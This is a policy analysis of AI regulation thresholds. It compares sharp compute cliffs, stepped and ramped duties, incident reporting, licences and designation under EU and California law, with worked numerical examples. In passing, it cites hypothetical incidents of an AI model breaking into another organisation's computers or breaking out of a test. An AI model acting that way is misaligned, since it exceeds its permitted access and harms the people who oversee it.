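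Filing an incident report has few direct consequences in either the EU or California. Under the European code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California's SB 53 requires only the date of the incident, the reason it is reportable, a brief account of events and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not authorise the state's emergency office to demand a follow-up. A company that reports therefore mostly risks embarrassment and lawsuits. Since reports don't move a company into a higher tier, graduated duties would do little to encourage reporting, and clearer definitions of reportable incidents would probably do more.

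Steep consequences are a bigger worry with the quarterly risk assessments that large developers send to California. A developer has to summarise only the assessments of internal use it chose to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by looking less carefully. Polinsky and Shavell describe this problem. It would be worse if an agency could restrict a company's releases based on the company's own findings, as one option in Anthropic's June proposal would allow.

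LawAI recommends that California define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they gained less from not looking for them. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including those below 10^26 operations, which would remove one reason to keep a particular model below that threshold.

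### Pilots and polluters

LawAI also suggests protecting companies from punishment when they report, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA later finds out from someone else. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

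Pilots have sent in more than a million reports, but that total doesn't show how many they would have sent without the protection, and voluntary reports are a poor guide to how often mistakes happen. The scheme would also be difficult to copy for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing the company's name from a report about a model that broke out of a test would do little to hide which company it was. The scheme would suit engineers inside the companies better, if an independent body could protect their identities from their employers.

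Pollution control is a closer comparison because companies do the reporting. Under a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 1995, a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation in some other way, that part is reduced by 75%. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so reporting lowers the fine without making the violation profitable.

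*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compares facilities that used this policy with others. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both findings fit the reporting rule, since recent enforcement raises the expected penalty for concealment and immunity lowers the penalty for disclosure. However, the study is observational, and regulators tend to inspect the facilities with the most problems, which also have more to report.

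The environmental evidence therefore supports leniency backed by inspections, but is less informative about leniency alone. It also concerns violations that a company could correct, whereas an AI developer that reports a dangerous ability may have no quick fix, and the regulator can't simply close the case.

### Letting developers choose their terms

A regulator might learn more from what a company chooses than from what it reports. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes licences that only companies meeting a standard would want to buy. Suppose a licence costs $10 million, and the regulator then tests the product on fresh data and lets the company earn $20 million multiplied by the share of tests it passes. A company that expects to pass 60% expects to earn $12 million, so it buys the licence. One that expects to pass 40% would earn $8 million and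 doesn't buy it, so the regulator can distinguish the two without asking how good their products are.

Singh and colleagues prove that such licences can separate the two groups exactly when any random mixture of failing products also fails (formally, the set of failing results must be *convex* and include its own boundary). Checklists usually break this condition. Suppose a product must pass 60% of the cases on each of two tests. One model passes 90% on the first test and 40% on the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random passes 65% on both. The regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but it will then turn away some companies that meet the standard.

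This is a serious limitation because most AI safety rules are checklists. An average is also the wrong measure for dangerous abilities, since a person who wants help with a weapon can keep asking until the weaker model answers. The theory assumes that companies already know how their products will perform, so it leaves out the decision to test. The paper's experiments concern fairness and misleading patterns in data, not catastrophic risk.

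In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposes letting companies choose among regulatory contracts. He starts from the fact that a regulator often can't see a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the developer takes advantage of this. He also reports working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms had chosen people more on merit than human judgement alone had. His account is evidence that legal exposure can make companies stop using a tool, but it doesn't show whether it makes them stop testing or hide results.

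This menu of two contracts, with invented terms, shows how the general idea could work. Under a light contract, a developer spends $5 million a year on reporting and pays $300 million if its model causes a serious incident. Under an audited contract, it spends $25 million on outside testing and pays $50 million after an incident.

| Developer's chance of a serious incident | Expected cost, light contract | Expected cost, audited contract | Choice |
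|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11 million | $26 million | Light |
| 7% | $26 million | $28.5 million | Light |
| 12% | $41 million | $31 million | Audited |

The riskier developer accepts the audits because they cost it less, and the regulator can learn from that choice what a questionnaire might not reveal. The menu of contracts also rewards testing. A developer that thinks its risk is equally likely to be 2% or 12% would treat it as 7%, choose the light contract and expect to pay $26 million. If it tested first, it could pick the better contract in either case and would pay $21 million on average, so knowing its risk is worth $5 million to it, even though that risk may turn out to be 12%.

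This works only if the developer can pay the penalty. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't pay a $300 million penalty, so with a 12% risk it would expect to pay only $17 million under the light contract and would choose it. The companies with the fewest assets would then get the lightest supervision. To prevent this, a regulator could offer the light contract only to developers with insurance or a deposit large enough to cover the penalty.

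## How graduated obligations change the incentive

A legislature that wants fewer developers to stop just below 10^26 operations could keep the same duties but phase them in as training compute increases. In the earlier compute model, crossing that threshold costs a developer $20 million at once. The law could instead reach $20 million in four steps, or raise the cost steadily until a training run reaches 10^27 operations. Developers would still scale down their models by the same total amount, but they would lose less profit by doing so and could have much less reason to dispute how regulators count operations.

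### Four steps and a ramp

Suppose ten developers plan training runs in each order of magnitude, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each loses (k/2)d² in profit if it trains d orders of magnitude below its preferred size, where k is $1 billion for all of them. They report honestly and treat each run as a separate decision.

Under the single cliff, the two of the ten developers that wanted to exceed the threshold by up to 0.2 orders of magnitude stop at it instead. The developer that cuts most loses almost $20 million. Because the loss grows with the square of the cut, the average loss is a third of that, and the two together lose $13.3 million.

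The $20 million can instead be split into four steps of $5 million, at 10^26, 1.8 × 10^26, 3.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations, each a quarter of an order of magnitude above the last. For a $5 million step, √(2F/k) is 0.1, so one developer stops below each step. Four developers hold back instead of two, but each cuts compute half as much on average and loses a quarter as much. Their combined loss is $6.7 million.

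On the ramp, the cost of the duties rises by $20 million between 10^26 and 10^27 operations and then stays level. As at the kink described earlier, each developer on the ramp reduces the size of its run by 0.02 orders of magnitude, or about 4.5%. Nearly all of the ten developers do this, and each of them loses about $0.2 million.

| Rule | Developers that cut compute | Largest cut | Combined lost profit | Compute forgone, in orders of magnitude | Duties paid by the ten |
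|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $20 million cliff | 2 | 37% | $13.3 million | 0.2 | $160 million |
| Four $5 million steps | 4 | 21% | $6.7 million | 0.2 | $105 million |
| Ramp | about 10 | 4.5% | $2.0 million | 0.2 | $96 million |

The compute forgone is the same for a reason. Add a developer's duties to its lost profit, and call the sum its total cost. If its preferred size rises slightly, its total cost rises at a rate of k times the amount by which it has cut its run. Developers that want less than 10^26 operations have a total cost of zero, and those that want far more than 10^27 have a total cost of F. The cuts in between must therefore account for the whole rise from zero to F. With D developers in each order of magnitude,

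total compute forgone = D × F / k = 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.2

The shape of the schedule does not appear in this formula, so the result holds for any schedule that starts at zero and ends at F, but it does depend on the even spacing. The cliff would hold back more compute than the ramp if most developers wanted slightly more than 10^26 operations, and less if most wanted nearly 10^27.

Measured in raw operations, the graduated rules reduce compute more than the cliff does, because they also shrink the larger runs. The reduction is about 5 × 10^25 operations under the cliff, 1.4 × 10^26 under the steps and 1.8 × 10^26 under the ramp.

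The graduated rules also require less safety work, as the last column shows, so part of the developers' gain comes from protecting the public less. A legislature could restore the full $160 million by starting the ramp at about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, but some of the money would then come from developers that were exempt under the cliff. Graduation prevents at most $11 million in lost profit here, which is small compared with the cost of the duties.

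### When avoiding the rule has a price

The argument for graduation is stronger when developers can dispute how many of their operations count toward a threshold. Suppose a developer can pay lawyers and accountants $6 million to establish that enough of its operations don't count, whatever the size of its model. Under a sharp threshold, this saves $20 million, so the developer comes out $14 million ahead. Under graduated obligations, it avoids a step that costs only $5 million, so the developer loses $1 million.

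Under a sharp threshold, only developers within 0.11 orders of magnitude of it, about one of the ten, would find it cheaper to cut compute than to pay lawyers to dispute the count. The other nine would dispute it, spending about $53 million in total and taking on none of the duties. Developers with far larger models would also dispute it, since they too owe $20 million. Under graduated obligations, no developer would dispute the count, and the ten would carry out $105 million of safety work.

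Graduated obligations give developers less reason to dispute their compute figures, which is a better reason to adopt them than the lost profit they prevent. Actually cutting compute is worthwhile only for developers close to the threshold, and the smaller model may be safer. A successful dispute can free a developer of any size from its duties without making its model safer, and it leaves the regulator with a misleading figure.

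In this example, each step has to add less to the burden than a dispute would cost. With a $20 million burden and a $6 million dispute, the law would need at least four steps. If a dispute cost only $1 million, it would need more than 20. At the cliff, a developer could save $20 million by removing a single operation from its count. On the ramp, it would have to remove about half the operations before the saving covered the $6 million dispute.

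The advantage of graduated obligations shrinks if one dispute can remove several steps. A developer that persuaded a court that the law didn't apply to it at all would save the same amount under either design. An accounting change that halved the reported count would take some developers down two steps and save them $10 million. The advantage can also shrink over time. If the duties recur every year and the legal bill comes only once, a $5 million step is worth disputing by the second year.

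The result also depends on underreporting having a fixed cost. In the earlier model of underreporting, a small lie cost almost nothing and larger ones cost progressively more. By the same reasoning as for compute, graduated obligations do not help in that model, and total underreporting is 0.8 orders of magnitude with the cliff, the steps or the ramp. This fits the case of the European carmakers, which gamed their emissions tests even though the fines rose gram by gram.

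### Why economists favour lighter rules for small firms

Economists call the practice of giving smaller firms lighter requirements *regulatory tiering*. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) justifies it by economies of scale in compliance. Suppose an audit costs every company $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm at a large company but only $100,000 at a small one. Auditing the small company costs $900,000 more than the harm it prevents. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, tiered rules can make some people better off than uniform rules without making anyone worse off.

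In their model, the government knows each firm's type, so a firm gains nothing by shrinking to look like a smaller one. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) drops that assumption. The regulator sees how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is, and exempts every firm whose output is below a threshold. Efficient firms produce more than the threshold and comply, moderately efficient firms cluster at it, and the least efficient firms stay below it.

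Kaplow finds that this clustering can benefit society. A firm that shrinks to become exempt does more harm per unit but makes fewer units. Suppose it would make 200 units under regulation, each causing $1 of harm, or 100 units if exempt. Shrinking reduces total harm from $200 to $150 if each exempt unit causes $1.50 of harm, but raises it to $300 if each causes $3. The firm at the margin is equally well off either way, so its own costs and profits cancel out and only the change in harm counts. For the same reason, costly compliance does not always justify a higher exemption.

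When a developer stops at 10^26 operations, the trade-off is similar, because the public gets a smaller model but fewer tests of it. Whether the public gains depends on how much the tests would have reduced the danger. So a regulator can't conclude that the threshold is in the wrong place just because models cluster below it.

Kaplow's ideal remedy is to tax output on both sides of the threshold according to the harm it causes. With a tax of $3 on each exempt unit and $1 on each regulated one, the firm would owe $300 if it shrank below the threshold and $200 if it complied. It would then weigh the harm along with its own costs, and the regulator could let firms choose whether to be regulated. Kaplow uses these taxes mainly as a benchmark, since governments rarely combine them with regulation. Such taxes would be especially hard to set for AI, because nobody knows the expected harm from each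 extra operation of training compute.

Kaplow also cites, as a warning about gradual rules, a study of Portuguese labour law by Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro. They argued that small costs built up as firms grew and discouraged further growth, without a large jump in costs at any one size. The ramp in the compute model works the same way. Measured in orders of magnitude, it holds back as much compute as the cliff, but a researcher looking for a cluster of models would find almost nothing.

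### Dimmers and light switches

Legal scholars have defended graduation on grounds of fairness and accuracy. Adam Kolber, a law professor, set out the main distinction, between smooth and bumpy laws, in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he compares a smooth law to a dimmer, which brightens a room gradually as the knob turns, and a bumpy law to a light switch, which does nothing until it reaches a critical point. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the limit is much smoother.

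Bumpiness can have severe consequences. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a prison sentence, while selling them at 1,001 feet does not. Kolber uses the term "rounding error" for the gap between the penalty someone receives and the one they deserve.

Kolber separates the choice between sharp and graduated obligations from the choice between precise rules and general standards. A ban on driving above 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard. Either can carry a flat fine or one that rises with the seriousness of the violation. Replacing a compute threshold with an official's judgement about danger would therefore not remove the sudden jump in obligations. If all the duties still begin when the official declares a model dangerous, developers will dispute that judgement instead of the compute calculation.

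Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that smooth laws also do less harm when legislators put the line in the wrong place. Suppose the right threshold was 2 × 10^26 operations and Congress chose 10^26. If developers didn't change their behaviour, the cliff would overcharge three of them by $20 million each, while the ramp would overcharge 13 by at most $6 million each. The total is $60 million in both cases, so the ramp is better only if one large overcharge does more damage than several small ones. That is clearly true for a start-up that could survive a $6 million bill but not a $20 million one.

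Kolber accepts that bumpy laws can be worth having, because they can make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give people clear notice. He also notes that people might overlook small increases in punishment and so not be deterred by them. A company's board might likewise overlook a series of small duties but discuss a large one before approving a training run.

*Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) argues that legislators can often replace sharp lines with sliding scales, and that doing so often serves their goals better. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a forum post, prefers a mathematical formula to a long list of brackets because the list makes regulations lengthy and opaque. Both proposals suit fines and taxes because money divides easily, but many AI duties are harder to divide. A duty to publish a safety framework can't be scaled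 by degrees, although a company can test more often or hire more evaluators as its models grow.

The forum post also includes an example of a steep penalty distorting a classification. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 12 pence could bring a death sentence, and juries sometimes understated the value of the goods to spare the thief. The jurors, like the New York teachers who raised borderline exam marks, seem to have had no financial motive.

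### France merges its thresholds and delays them

France tried to soften its thresholds with the PACTE law of May 2019. Before the law, small and medium-sized companies faced 199 thresholds in 49 categories, according to Business France (2024), the government agency that promotes investment. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, write that the law aimed to reduce the effects of thresholds that can hold back a company's growth.

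The government's plan grouped the thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. This makes the law easier to follow but less graduated, since each remaining threshold carries more duties. Fidal's *Pacte*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of written internal rules, which companies used to need from 20 employees and now need from 50, so more duties now begin at 50.

The PACTE Law graduates obligations by delaying them. Soulier Avocats' *What are the labor implications of the so-called PACTE Law* explains that crossing a threshold upward now takes effect only after a company has been at or above it for five consecutive calendar years, while falling below it takes effect after one. A five-year delay cuts the present cost of crossing by 60% for a company that discounts future costs by 20% a year, but by only 22% for one that discounts them by 5%.

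The delay creates a new way to avoid the duties. Business France confirms that a company that drops below the threshold has to start the five years again. A company could avoid the duties indefinitely by employing 52 people for four years and 49 in the fifth, then repeating the pattern. Fidal notes that the five-year rule does not apply to the social and economic committee, the successor to the works council, so part of the old sharp threshold at 50 employees remains.

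A five-year delay would be too long for frontier AI. If a developer's training runs grow fourfold each year, they become about a thousand times larger in five years. Even during a three-month delay, they would grow by 41%.

### American banks after 2018

The United States made its bank regulation more graduated by adding tiers. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules from $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories by size and by features such as heavy use of short-term funding. This policy, known as tailoring, mostly reduced the obligations of banks in the lower categories.

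Silicon Valley Bank was in the lowest of the four categories when it failed in March 2023. In a review that April, the Fed concluded that tailoring and a change in its supervisors' attitude had weakened standards, added complexity and encouraged less assertive supervision. It also blamed the bank's managers, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough on the problems they found. The Fed thought stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

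This is poor evidence against graduation itself, because the reform added tiers and loosened the rules at the same time. A system with the same four categories and tougher duties in the lowest might have worked better. But the case shows how legislators can use graduation to weaken a law. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did something similar when they limited outside verification to a new top tier, which made the law more graduated by requiring less of the companies in the middle.

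### Four ways to graduate AI duties

The cheapest option is to start light duties well below the main threshold, such as registration and compute reports, which would show regulators which developers stop just short of it. Suppose $1 million of the $20 million burden starts at 3 × 10^25 operations and the rest stays at 10^26. The incentive to stay below 10^26 would hardly change, since developers that wanted up to 1.57 times that amount would still stop there, compared with 1.58 times before. A small cluster might form just below 3 × 10^25, but only among developers that wanted up to 11% more than that. Applying the light duties to every developer would prevent this smaller cluster.

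An early-warning level can reduce the sudden cost of reaching a capability threshold, much of which comes from delay. Suppose a company needs six months to build the safeguards for a dangerous model, and each month's delay costs it $10 million. If the company learns of the danger only when the model is finished, it loses $60 million. If an earlier test prompts it to start preparing four months before then, the delay is only two months and the company loses $20 million. The warning level should require little more than preparation and more frequent testing, or companies will have a reason to avoid reaching that level too.

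The disputes over capability ratings lend some support to early warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic were more willing to accept a higher tier when they had already built the safeguards it required. An early warning would give a company more time to build them, though that work would be wasted if the model turned out to be harmless.

Legislators can also phase in duties after a company crosses the line. Illinois will require audits a year after the rest of its law takes effect, but that date is the same for every company, so one that first qualifies in 2029 will face the audit along with the other duties. A phase-in that starts when each company crosses the line could require incident reports immediately, a safety framework within a month and an audit within six months. Duties that protect people from a model already in use should apply immediately, because the danger is already present.

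A fourth approach is to strengthen safeguards as evidence of danger accumulates. Under the earlier formula, a company facing an $80 million tier and a potential loss of $100 million should wait until it is 80% sure the model is dangerous. Suppose that tier consists of the three measures below, which the company can add separately.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent if the model is dangerous | Probability at which it pays |
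|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on dangerous requests | $10 million | $50 million | 20% |
| Monitoring of users | $20 million | $30 million | 67% |
| Stronger protection against theft | $50 million | $20 million | never |

The company would install the filter much earlier than under a single tier. But the theft protection would never be worth its cost to the company, though the public might gain a great deal from it, so the law would still have to require it at some point. Separating the measures helps only because some are better value than others. If each prevented losses in proportion to its cost, the company would wait until 80% to adopt any of them.

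OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex when it applied the cybersecurity safeguards it had ready but held back those for long-range autonomy. A graduated rule could make such a choice legitimate if it tied each safeguard to a level of evidence in advance. Otherwise, a company could adopt just the measures it found convenient.

### More lines to check

Each added step gives regulators another threshold to enforce. Suppose they can estimate a developer's compute from outside to within 0.1 orders of magnitude, and need a $1 million audit for any developer closer than that to a threshold. In the compute model, once developers have responded to the rules, three of the ten need an audit under the cliff and eight under the four steps. All ten need one under the ramp, because every developer's bill depends on its exact compute.

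| Rule | Audits | Lost profit plus audits at $1 million each | Lost profit plus audits at $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cliff | 3 | $16.3 million | $19.3 million |
| Four steps | 8 | $14.7 million | $22.7 million |
| Ramp | 10 | $12.0 million | $22.0 million |

Graduated obligations are slightly cheaper overall at $1 million per audit, but a sharp threshold is cheaper at $2 million. The regulator could save money under graduated obligations by tolerating small errors, since a mistake of 0.1 orders of magnitude changes the bill by only $2 million. These totals leave out disputes, which could easily cost more than the audits. Graduated obligations are therefore most attractive where disputes are expensive to start and the measured quantity is cheap to verify. Revenue meets these conditions better than capability ratings do.

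### Light tiers that become a ceiling

Companies may treat a light tier's requirements as all that society expects of them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak requirement could make a product less safe than no requirement. In the paper's model, one developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer raises safety from zero to b₀ at a cost of b₀². The specialist then raises it to b₁ at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². Safer products sell better, so the developer and specialist earn a joint revenue of b₁, which they split equally in this example.

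Without a law, each developer adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a law now requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The first developer can stop investing in safety, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.240 to earn 0.245, a net gain of about 0.005, while the first developer earns 0.245 without spending anything. The product's safety level ends up at 0.49, slightly lower than before the law.

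Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the model, some weak requirement on the specialist will backfire however the two developers divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. A stronger law that covers both can help everyone. If the first developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each earns a profit of 0.25. Both would have liked this arrangement before the law, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

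The model is about dividing responsibility between two companies, so it applies to light tiers only by analogy. The nearest case in AI law would be a light tier for start-ups that adapt a larger company's AI model. If legislators relied on that tier alone, the larger company could leave the safety work to the start-ups. The American laws put their main duties on large developers, which makes this less likely.

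There is some evidence that firms in a lighter tier do worse. Kaplow cites research showing that American companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting, and that their reports were poorer than those of companies only moderately above the exemption's size limit. The companies that chose to stay small may have had more to hide, so the lighter rules may not explain the whole difference.

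### Dangers that arrive all at once

Graduated duties fit dangers that grow gradually. If a model can suddenly help a novice make a biological weapon when its predecessor could not, it makes sense to increase safeguards suddenly too. Kolber's argument for smooth laws depends on the premise that what the law responds to, such as blame or dangerousness, varies smoothly, so it does not support a gradual response to a real jump in danger.

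A safeguard at half strength may also provide far less than half the protection. Suppose a filter blocks half of all requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. A rule that required a 50% filter at one level and a 99% filter at the next would leave the public almost unprotected between those levels.

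Even with graduated obligations, the leading developers would often cross several steps at once. Their successive flagship models were 0.6 orders of magnitude apart in the earlier example, and the steps here are 0.25 apart. One new model could cross two or three steps, and its developer would then face $10 million or $15 million of new duties. Smaller developers that grow more slowly would benefit more from the steps.

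These objections apply mainly to the safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Reporting, testing and preparation can begin earlier and increase gradually, even if a developer must have all the strongest protections in place before it releases a dangerous model.

### Whether automation would shrink the cliffs

If AI made compliance much less burdensome, legislators might not need to replace a sharp threshold with graduated obligations. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI systems will increasingly be able to run safety tests, look for security flaws, write transparency reports and notify regulators of incidents. Some developers already use AI to search their models for weaknesses.

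Because of the square root in the compute model, a 75% cut in costs would only halve the range of developers that stop at the threshold. Some costs will also be hard to reduce through automation. O'Keefe and Frazier mention physical security at data centres, tests that need human participants and compulsory waiting periods. Suppose these make up $8 million of the $20 million, and AI reduces the rest by 90%. Crossing the threshold would still cost $9.2 million, and developers that wanted to use up to 1.37 times the threshold compute would stop at the threshold. Automation would help least with the highest capability tiers, where a company may have to delay a release until its safeguards work.

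O'Keefe and Frazier propose keeping the cost low from the start with an *automatability trigger*, under which a law would take effect only once AI could handle much of the compliance work. Their example is a law restricting the export of models that could help someone without advanced training engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. If that were the only cost of crossing a compute threshold, developers would stop at the threshold only if they had wanted to exceed it by about 1% or less.

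Current thresholds are meant to limit the duties to companies that can afford them. A trigger would instead cap the cost for every company, and it would give AI firms a reason to build the necessary tools. But the dangerous ability might arrive before the automated test for it, and the law would then take effect too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, along with the difficulty of measuring how much a tool would save each company. They also warn that someone could misuse an automated test for dangerous models as a training signal to build such a model.

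Cheap automated compliance would also weaken the case for exempting small companies, which Brock and Evans based on economies of scale. If a test costs $10,000, a start-up that can afford a large training run can afford the test. Legislators could then require the test of every developer, so that none could avoid it by staying below a threshold, and keep the higher tiers for duties that still need people, secure buildings or time.

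## Ways to discourage gaming while keeping a sharp line

A legislature can also keep one sharp threshold, where every duty starts at once, and make stopping just below it less profitable for developers. Some duties can't be divided into steps, and a single number has other advantages.

### Why a single number is useful

In comments to an expert group advising California (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*), Arnold and Bernardo (2025) accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no better justified than one of 66, but governments still have to pick a number. They also think compute thresholds are clear enough in practice, because training runs usually differ in size by factors of ten or more. A company planning a run of 10^24 operations can tell that a threshold of 10^26 doesn't cover it, whatever the courts decide about synthetic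 data.

A sharp threshold also makes it easy for the public to tell which models are covered. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Graduated obligations would differ for each developer, leaving no obvious list to publish.

The threshold also exempts companies for which compliance would cost more than the harm it prevents. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a company that could pay for the run could probably pay for some safety tests. Research cited by Heim and Koessler found that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, so this protection weakens as smaller companies become able to reach the same threshold.

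### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter because it is loosely related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring more risk, but each link has exceptions. They would therefore keep the duties that compute triggers provisional and cheap to comply with, except where the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies reach it.

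Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before studying the ecological risk in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the debate over California's vetoed 2024 bill, argues that without a compute threshold to filter models, regulators would have to test every new one, which would ruin many start-ups. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a full test costs $200,000. Ten of the models are dangerous, and nine of those are among the 20 that used the most compute. Testing all 1,000 costs $200 million and finds all ten, while testing the top 20 costs $4 million and finds nine.

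Finding the tenth dangerous model therefore costs $196 million. That would be worth spending if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but not if it could do little damage. The article assumed that new dangers would appear first in the largest models, which is less safe to assume now that some models below 10^26 operations have advanced the state of the art. At the $10,000 per test that O'Keefe and Frazier envisage, finding the tenth model would cost only $9.8 million.

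A filter also weakens the incentive to stop short, but mainly for developers that expect to pass the tests. In the compute model, suppose that notification and testing cost $1 million, and the other $19 million of duties apply only if the tests find a dangerous ability. A developer that puts the chance of this at 5% expects crossing the threshold to cost $1.95 million, so it stops there only if it wanted to exceed it by up to 15%. One that puts the chance at 90% expects to pay $18.1 million and stops if it wanted to exceed the threshold by up to 55%, almost the same as under the full $20 million cliff. Developers with the most dangerous models therefore still have a strong reason to stay below the threshold and avoid the tests.

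### Designating models below the line

The EU partly addresses that problem by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 operations under Article 51. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the compute used (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). Recital 111 describes these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold.

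The table shows how much the chance of designation weakens the motive to stop at the $20 million cliff in the compute model, assuming that a developer above the threshold cannot escape the duties.

| Chance of designation below the line | Expected saving from stopping short | Largest planned run that stops at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | 1.58 times the threshold |
| 25% | $15 million | 1.49 times |
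| 50% | $10 million | 1.39 times |
| 75% | $5 million | 1.26 times |
| 90% | $2 million | 1.16 times |

Because of the square root, occasional designation has little effect. The Commission would have to designate three-quarters of the models just below the threshold to halve the range, measured in orders of magnitude. Late designation weakens the deterrent further, because under the Commission's guidelines the duties begin only when it tells the provider of its decision. If that happens nine months into a model's 18-month commercial life, the provider has already avoided half the cost, so even certain designation deters only as much as a 50% chance of designation does in the table. A provider that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission is worse off than one designated below it, since it owes the duties from the day of crossing and may also face a fine.

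Designation can cover a model whose developer cut its compute and recovered the lost ability through distillation. But the Commission has to find such models first, and their providers don't have to notify it.

### Letting developers rebut a presumption

The right to rebut the EU's presumption lowers the cost of crossing the threshold for a developer whose model uses a lot of compute but isn't very capable. If arguing the case costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of success, the expected cost of crossing falls from $20 million to $5 million. The developer then stops at the threshold only if it would otherwise have exceeded it by up to 26%. A developer of a leading model, with perhaps a 5% chance of success, would gain nothing by trying.

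The saving would be smaller, because under the guidelines the duties apply until the Commission accepts the provider's argument. A provider also can't argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless. A provider whose argument is accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The main drawback is that the provider benefits from evidence that its model is weak. It can supply poor benchmark results or make little effort to get the model's best performance, much as a company can when it rates its own model. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models in August 2026, so it can check the provider's evidence, but each check takes skilled staff away from other work.

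### Averages, alternatives and revisions

A legislature can also make the measured quantity harder to game, for example by averaging it over several years. A company with $501 million in annual revenue can get below a $500 million threshold by moving slightly more than $1 million of sales into the next year. If the threshold applied to a three-year average and that average were $501 million, the company would have to move more than $3 million, and the delayed sales would drop out of the average a year later than they otherwise would.

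Averaging revenue over three years suits companies whose size changes slowly. If a company's revenue doubles every year, its three-year average is 58% of its latest annual figure. The company would reach a $500 million threshold when its annual revenue is about $857 million, roughly nine months later than it would under a one-year rule. Silicon Valley Bank benefited from a similar lag while it was growing.

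Averaging across a group of companies would be worse. Suppose a group has one laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and three affiliates whose largest models took 10^25 each. The average is 5.75 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and the group could lower it again by setting up another small affiliate. A revenue threshold should apply to the whole group's total, as California's does, but a compute threshold should apply to the group's largest model, which is the one most likely to be dangerous.

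Joining two conditions with "or" instead of "and" makes avoidance more expensive. Suppose a developer is above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and the duties cost $10 million. Getting below the revenue threshold would cost it $3 million, and getting below the compute threshold would cost $12 million. If the law applies only to companies above both, the developer spends $3 million to avoid the duties. If the law applies to companies above either one, the developer would have to spend $15 million to get below both, so it accepts the duties.

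But an "or" rule covers many more companies than an "and" rule. If 20 companies exceed the compute threshold, 30 exceed the revenue threshold and ten exceed both, an "and" rule covers ten companies and an "or" rule covers 40. Twenty of those 40 have high revenue but no large model, and they might include supermarkets unless the law sets further conditions. Each measure in an "or" rule should therefore be a sign of danger on its own.

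Versions of the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 came closer to this. According to Transformer, they covered models that passed a compute threshold, cost more than a certain amount to train, or had abilities similar to those of models above that threshold. Transformer calls the last condition a "fudge", and applying it would require testing smaller models. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to cover the most capable models, or with user numbers to cover the most widely used. But user numbers are available only after release, which is too late for some dangers.

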